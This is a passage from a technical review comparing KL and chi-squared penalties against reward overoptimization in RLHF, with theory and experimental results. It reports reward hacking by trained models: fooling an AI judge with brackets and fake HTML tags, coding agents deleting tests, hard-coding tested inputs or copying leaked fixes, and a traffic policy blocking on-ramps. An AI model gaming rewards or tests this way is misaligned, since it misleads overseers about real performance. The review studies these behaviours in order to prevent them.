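On these curves, the gain falls back to zero once the KL reaches, for best-of-n, 4 times its value at the peak, or, for reinforcement learning, about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data gave higher peaks.

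In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL but did not change the gold score at that KL, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how fast the policy changes, even without a penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The gold score still declined after correcting for response length.

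In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). The number of comparisons M sets a second limit, which grows like √(log M). The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) fitted the peak gain well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but log M fitted almost equally well (0.990). In these experiments, they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

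### A rare exploit under three penalties

A limit like σ√(2K) depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit, such as a strange string of symbols, once in a million responses. The proxy mistakenly gives the exploit a reward of a million and all other responses about zero. The table shows what happens when the policy produces the exploit more often.

| New probability of the exploit | Gain in expected proxy reward | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
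|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| 50% | about 500,000 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Forward KL barely increases when a rare output becomes more common, because the reference model almost never samples it. An exploit that started out a thousand times rarer would give the same forward KL. Reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the exploit has become more likely, while chi-squared grows with the factor itself.

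None of the three penalties prevents the exploit at an ordinary weight. With β = 1, the best policy uses the exploit almost always under either KL penalty and half the time under chi-squared. Limiting its use to 0.1% would require a β of about 1,000,000 for forward KL, 145,000 for reverse KL and 500 for chi-squared. Even the smallest of these would almost stop useful learning. If two ordinary responses start out equally likely and one earns a full unit more reward, training with a chi-squared penalty at β = 500 raises the better one's probability only from 50% to 50.025%.

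Korbak and colleagues distinguish failures of the target distribution from failures to approximate it. This reward hacking is a failure of the target, because even a policy that matched its tilted target perfectly would produce almost nothing but the exploit.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso generalize this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the reference model. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error greater than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

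Suppose another exploit has a reward of a billion and a base probability of one in a billion. Raising its probability to one in a million adds about 1,000 to the expected reward, as before, but the reverse KL is now only 0.000006 nats. If the tail contains ever more extreme exploits like this, the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Its true utility stays about the same as the reference model's because so few of its responses change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

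With a light tail, the same gain requires a much larger reverse KL. If the base probability of a reward of a million were e^(−1,000,000), raising it to 0.1% would give a reverse KL of about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks toward zero.

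The researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on text from a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was a very poor exploit, because a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward while having a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model.

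These results are only partly reassuring. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. On the other hand, the heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL exist, and training might not find them. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing among the roughly 100,000 proofs generated in each run of the Lean experiment.

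Light-tailed errors alone are not enough to make a KL penalty safe. The favorable result also assumes that errors are independent of utility, which is its weakest assumption. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because errors and utility were related. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but only responses of middling quality have any error. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large errors, so selecting ever more strictly for the proxy returns average utility to where it started.

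### What chi-squared can bound

Chi-squared has a useful property that KL lacks. For any quantity measured on responses, the difference between its average under the policy and its average under the reference model is at most

(standard deviation under the reference) × √χ²(π || ref)

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a closely related bound. Applied to the reward model's error, it guarantees a small average error on the policy's text when both the squared error on the reference model's text and the chi-squared divergence are small. KL divergence gives a comparable guarantee only with further assumptions about the tail.

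For the exploit with a reward of a million, the proxy's standard deviation under the reference is 1,000 and chi-squared is 1, so the bound allows a gain of 1,000, which the exploit achieves. But the bound is useful only if the standard deviation is finite and reasonably small. For the exploit with a reward of a billion, chi-squared is only 0.001, so a chi-squared penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking when the proxy has a tail with infinite variance.

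### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this property into DPO. Since plain chi-squared doesn't fit the derivation of f-DPO, they add reverse KL to it, which keeps every probability above zero. Their chi-squared is half the usual one, so the combined generator is ½(t − 1)² + t log t, where t = π(y)/ref(y), and its derivative is t + log t. The margin becomes

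m = β ( t_w + log t_w ) − β ( t_l + log t_l )

where w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. DPO has only the logarithms. The method, χPO, also clips the margin to a fixed range.

The extra term makes the margin grow much faster when the policy moves far from the reference. To predict a preference with 88% confidence at β = 0.1, DPO needs a 485-million-fold change in odds, whereas χPO needs the preferred response to become only 18 times as likely as under the reference while the rejected one's probability stays the same. If true rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy under the mixed penalty can make a response at most about 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the reference, or 11 times at β = 0.1. Under reverse KL alone, the limit is e^(1/β), or about 22,000 times.

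The guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs and a set Π of candidate policies, the shortfall in true reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the margins, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is the average of π*(y)/ref(y) over π*'s own responses, which equals one plus the usual chi-squared divergence. If π* always gives a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, C is 100, and χPO needs 100 times as much data as it would need to match the reference. So χPO can do about as well as any policy that the data covers well, but it may miss good responses that the reference rarely gives. DPO's guarantees instead depend on the candidate policy that the data covers worst.

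The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the candidates include the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also requires a β suited to the comparison policy, which nobody knows in advance. The factor e^(2R) makes the bound very loose unless rewards have a small range.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe response that the reference model gives half the time, with a reward of 0.5, and two rare responses with rewards of 1 and 0. The data probably includes neither rare response, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does, and each has a probability of 0.005% and β is 0.01, DPO's best policy gives the worthless response almost every time, while χPO's gives it about 0.2% of the time. Raising β to 0.1 would lower DPO's rate to about 1.5%, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder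 case in which no value of β works well for DPO.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more robust to a small β and to long training. But at equal β it has the stronger penalty, and its policy stayed closer to the reference in KL too. When each method used its best settings, the difference was only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is easier to tune, and doesn't show that it gives better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

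### Penalizing visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrived at a chi-squared penalty by defining reward hacking differently. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. For instance, in a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. But a policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

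If r is the correlation, and each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. The right-hand side can be used as an objective to maximize, with a heavier penalty when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

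The correlation r is hard to estimate. If ordinary true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the exploit with a reward of a million reduces r to about 0.001, and the theorem offers almost no protection. Yet a sample of 10,000 of the base model's responses has a 99% chance of not including the exploit, so someone who estimated r from that sample could conclude that the proxy was nearly perfect.

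Chi-squared here compares the states and actions two policies visit, not just the actions they choose in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence between visited states with a classifier, as GAIL does, and tuned the weight of each penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

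| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
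| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters that happened without a penalty. In the glucose simulation, penalizing divergence in visited states mattered far more than switching from KL to chi-squared, similar to the effect of matching visited states in imitation learning. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the gridworld, a small test problem about watering tomatoes. When the penalty covered only states, not actions, KL did better than chi-squared in two of the four environments.

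For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing states and actions is the same as penalizing actions alone, so the methods can differ only in which divergence they use. In that setting, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect visited states to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

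### When the penalty blocks real improvement

A divergence penalty discourages both responses that exploit the reward and responses that are better than anything the reference model normally writes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show both effects on grade-school math in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, using as the reward either an exact check of the answer or a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

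| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no KL penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy. Adding the penalty prevented this. Models in these experiments learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With the exact check, where there was less to exploit, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. Some recent recipes for training reasoning models, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks with exact checks.

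The alternative in the last row penalizes the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward hardly changes when their weights change slightly. The idea is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the proxy reward. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in all four columns, though Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could worsen reward hacking if a proxy gave high rewards to a broad region of wrong answers.

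They also reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. For perfectly trained policies, several resets are equivalent to a single penalty with a smaller β. But lowering β did not produce the same improvement, so the path of training must matter as well as the target.

For both model sizes Ackermann and colleagues tested, training on the exact check without any penalty gave higher accuracy than training on the AI judge with the best regularization. This suggests that the quality of the reward matters more than the choice of penalty. However, they did not compare forward KL, reverse KL and chi-squared, and there seems to be no direct test of how the choice among them affects reward hacking in reasoning models.

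Even a crude improvement to the reward can be more effective than changing the divergence. In the earlier example, the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time. If the designers cap the proxy at 1, the reward for a correct answer, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 is still almost always correct and uses the one-in-a-million exploit only 0.001% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also suggest bounded rewards, but warn that a bound can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

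A cap also doesn't help when cheating earns the same reward as honest work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent must fix a bug in a software project and earns a reward if hidden tests pass. Known exploits include deleting tests and writing code that handles only the tested inputs. The paper focuses on another exploit, in which the agent finds the official fix in later project history that the environment's builders failed to remove.

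Suppose the reference model copies the leaked fix in 1% of attempts and solves the problem honestly in 0.1%. Both pass the tests, so a KL penalty in either direction preserves their ten-to-one ratio. With reverse KL at β = 0.1, the best policy copies the leaked fix in about 91% of attempts and solves the problem honestly in about 9%. A stronger penalty would make both less common, whereas deleting the later history would remove this exploit without making honest solutions less common.

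## Why direct comparisons of the two directions disagree

Several reinforcement learning papers have swapped forward KL for reverse KL within one method and reported which version did better. Their results conflict, even though these look like the cleanest tests available. Much of the conflict seems to come from what the papers compared and how their code estimated the divergence.

### Conflicting results

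PPO training usually keeps the policy close to the initial model and limits how far it moves from the version that generated the latest batch of responses. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a reverse-KL penalty for both constraints in a method called Dual-PPO. A variant, Dual-Mix-PPO, uses forward KL for the second. Over three seeds, this variant learned more steadily but ended with a lower reward. The researchers conclude that mass-covering made the policy too cautious.

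*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that reverse KL did better than forward KL, this time as a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model during math training. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for math.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They noticed that GRPO gradually suppresses unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, penalizes divergence from a copy of the current policy that excludes tokens less than 2% as likely as the top one. Forward KL to this copy clearly beat reverse KL. Forward KL also did better in Li and colleagues' DPH-RL experiments, where it penalized divergence from the initial model.

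| Experiment | Model and task | Other distribution | β | Measure | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, helpful chat | Latest sampling policy | 0.02 (reverse-KL runs) | Score from an AI judge | Reverse |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, math | Fixed reference model | 0.01 | Pass@16 | Reverse, on five of six benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, math | Filtered copy of the current policy | 1.0 | Accuracy | Forward |
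| Kruszewski and colleagues | 7B prover, Lean | Base model's correct answers | None | Pass@1 and pass@256 | Reverse for pass@1, forward for pass@256 |

### Different distributions to match

These experiments differ in which distribution the policy has to stay close to. In Dual-PPO, it is a policy from very recently in training, so the two distributions can't be far apart, and forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. For example, if the probability of one of two options moves from 50% to 52%, both divergences are 0.0008 nats. A large effect of direction is therefore surprising, and the way forward KL is estimated may explain it better than mass-covering does.

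Lp-Reg has a different problem. Let S be the total probability of the tokens that survive the filter. The copy divides their probabilities by S, so

KL(copy || π) = −log S

In the runs that compared the two directions, Lp-Reg kept rebuilding its filtered copy from the current policy. This weakens the protection that Huang and colleagues attribute to forward KL, which they say keeps rare tokens alive because the penalty grows steeply as their probability approaches zero. If "wait" becomes half as likely in the policy, it becomes about half as likely in the copy too, and the penalty hardly changes. The divergence is also small, at about 0.02 nats if the filter removes 2% of the probability. Its gradient moves probability from the removed tokens to the surviving ones in proportion to how likely those already are, so a rare token gains little.

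Reverse KL to the same copy is infinite because the policy gives some probability to tokens that have zero probability in the copy. To make the penalty finite, the code has to replace those zeros with a small number, and the size of the penalty depends on which number is chosen. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about the two directions in general.

The Lean experiment measures the divergence between the model and a target distribution that already includes the reward, so reducing the divergence does not work against the reward the way a penalty does.

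Even Yao and colleagues' result, which uses the standard reference model, depends on how the penalty is computed. With the k3 estimator (defined below), reverse KL averaged 52.4% pass@16 over the six benchmarks and forward KL 47.8%. This is unexpected because forward KL is mass-covering, which should help most when a model gets many attempts. Centering the penalty by subtracting an average shrank reverse KL's lead to 1.5 points. On MATH-500, reverse KL fell from 84.8% to 68.3%, below forward KL's 75.2%. Centering changed the scores as much as switching direction did. The paper's standard deviations come from resampling the model's answers, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

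### A correct value with the wrong gradient

No one can sum over every possible response, so training has to estimate the KL penalty from samples. The two most common estimators come from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Both average to KL(π || ref) over the policy's samples, because r averages to 1. Engineers often prefer k3 because it is less noisy and never negative.

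However, training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the penalty's value can have a bad gradient. The policy affects the average through both the number computed for each sample and how often that sample is produced. Code that adds the estimate to the loss accounts only for the change in the number, while code that adds it to the reward accounts only for the change in frequency. Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos identified the resulting biases theoretically in 2025. *A Comedy of Estimators* derives the gradient for each combination of estimator and placement, and trains language models with all of them.

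Suppose the policy gives token A 80% and token B 20%, while the reference gives each 50%. The reverse KL is 0.193 nats, and both estimators give this value on average, but their gradients are far apart. The table shows the gradient on A's raw score, where a positive value moves A back toward 50%.

| Estimator | Added to | Gradient | Equivalent penalty | Training in *A Comedy of Estimators* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
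| k1 | Reward | 0.22 | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | None | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Loss | 0.30 | Forward KL | Stable |
| k3 | Reward | −0.08 | A push away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |

GRPO normally adds k3 to the loss, so its "reverse-KL penalty" follows the gradient of a forward KL at each token, averaged over the policy's own text. This is the same hybrid as forward-KL distillation on student-generated text. A GRPO run reported as using reverse KL, such as the one that preserved coverage on the Lean prover, may have followed forward KL if it used the standard code. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss would fix this, since 0.30 − 0.08 gives the correct 0.22.

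Comparing k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss is thus close to comparing reverse with forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* made this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on math, with several values of β and three seeds. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. The k1 runs had lower entropy, and the k3 runs had a lower forward KL from the initial model, as expected from mode-seeking and mass-covering penalties. This is probably the best evidence here that reverse KL gives better accuracy, although higher values of β hurt both versions. In a separate test on code reasoning, training with no penalty worked best.

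However, the two versions differ in more than direction. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how large their penalties are. Adding k1 to the reward accounts for this effect, but adding k3 to the loss does not. Yao and colleagues consider this omission the main flaw in GRPO's penalty. Their method, FRPO, penalizes each token by the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones.

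### What the estimators do to the conflicting results

These gradients cast doubt on two of the comparisons. In Dual-Mix-PPO, the forward penalty for a sampled token is r log r, where r is now the latest sampling policy's probability divided by the current policy's. This penalty has the correct average value, but He and colleagues put it into the advantage, which PPO treats as a fixed number. The gradient therefore accounts for changes in how often the policy produces each token, but not for changes in the penalty itself. If the latest sampling policy gave A and B 50% each and the current one gives A 80%, the penalty's gradient on A's score is −0.41 instead of the correct 0.30. As written, the penalty would push the current policy away from the latest sampling policy instead of keeping it close. That would not explain why training was steadier, so the code may differ from the formula. Until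 someone checks the code, the lower final reward is weak evidence against forward KL.

Yao and colleagues define the forward version of the k1 estimator as log(ref/π), which correctly estimates forward KL on samples from the reference model. On the policy's own samples, it averages to minus the reverse KL, so penalizing it would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model. They don't explain how they adapted the estimator to the policy's samples. In their tests, the choice between k1 and k3 mattered most under forward KL.

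Another apparent conflict probably comes from how the algorithms scale rewards. Adding k1 to the reward worked best in *A Comedy of Estimators*, but the version of GRPO with KL in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes Yao and colleagues tested. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. For a right-or-wrong reward, this multiplies the gradient of the model's accuracy p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. When the reward includes the KL penalty, GRPO rescales the penalty too. The runs cited from *A Comedy of Estimators* used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

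The same scaling makes β hard to compare across papers. If the penalty stays outside the normalization, as in ordinary GRPO, its weight relative to the reward is β/2 on the easier prompt and β/10 on the harder one. The penalties in two papers that both report β = 0.01 may therefore have quite different strengths.

### Whether the divergence or the target causes collapse

Better estimators would not resolve the disagreement over what causes diversity collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the collapse to using reverse KL to fit a limited model to the target, while GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target itself.

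The conflicting accounts partly explain different losses of diversity. With right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted target makes correct answers more likely on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so a policy that matched it would have at least the base model's coverage. The prover trained with GRPO had less coverage than its base model, so something other than the target must have caused the drop, though poor generalization to the test problems may have contributed. With graded rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, because forward KL cannot recover a good answer to which the target gives almost no probability.

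Their explanations make different predictions for large models. The first two rows of the table each give one way Kruszewski and colleagues think the divergence could matter, and the last row gives GX-Chen and colleagues' view.

| Cause of lost variety | With a larger model | With longer training | If α rises during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot fit the target | The directions become more alike | The difference remains | Same variety as with a high α throughout |
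| The directions follow different paths | The difference may remain | The difference shrinks, unless rare answers have stopped appearing in samples | More variety than with a high α throughout |
| The target lacks variety | Both directions lose variety | Both directions lose variety | No lasting effect |

The experiments above differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of model size. Yao and colleagues' main results allow a closer comparison, testing FRPO against GRPO's usual penalty at three model sizes. With 1.7 billion parameters, average pass@16 across six math benchmarks was 52.2% for FRPO and 50.9% for the usual penalty. The corresponding scores were 66.6% and 68.3% with 4 billion parameters, and 72.6% and 61.8% with 30 billion. If the usual penalty acts like forward KL, the difference between the directions was largest in the largest model, contrary to the capacity explanation.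 But with the usual penalty, the 30-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion-parameter one, so unstable training may account for much of the gap.

### Moving α during training

Kruszewski and colleagues proposed raising α gradually during training and comparing the result with a model trained at a high α throughout, but they left this test for future work. If both models trained for the same number of steps, the one with the rising α might show more variety only because it had spent less time near reverse KL, leaving it less accurate and not yet collapsed. To rule this out, the researchers would need to keep training both models at the final α until their scores stopped changing, then compare coverage at equal accuracy. It would also help to start at a high α and gradually lower it. If a model that had collapsed regained its variety as α fell, limited capacity could not have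 prevented it from holding several answers.

The test should include several model sizes. It should also measure how varied the trained model's answers are on some of the training problems, where the target is known. Researchers can estimate how often each correct answer should appear by sampling many answers from the base model. They could then see whether the trained model matches a narrow target or is narrower than its target, which coverage on new problems cannot show.

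### Controls for a decisive comparison

A decisive comparison of the two directions as penalties would keep the policy close to the same fixed model in both cases and compute both divergences on the same text. Because the two directions average over different models' responses, it would need to test each direction on responses from both models, as some distillation experiments have done. At each token, the code can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on the k1 or k3 estimators. Researchers can also test the code on a toy problem with a known gradient to catch a wrong sign before training starts.

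A fair comparison tests each direction at several values of β, including zero, because the same β gives penalties of different strength in the two directions. It compares the variety and accuracy of models that have reached the same reward. It also needs several training seeds, because on a competition with 30 problems, solving one more raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than some of the differences that papers attribute to direction.

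Researchers could separate the effect of direction from that of the target by repeating these comparisons with rewards that even out the target, using the version of MARA that works under both penalties. If variety returned equally under both directions, that would strongly support GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation. If it returned only under forward KL, the target could not fully explain the loss of variety.
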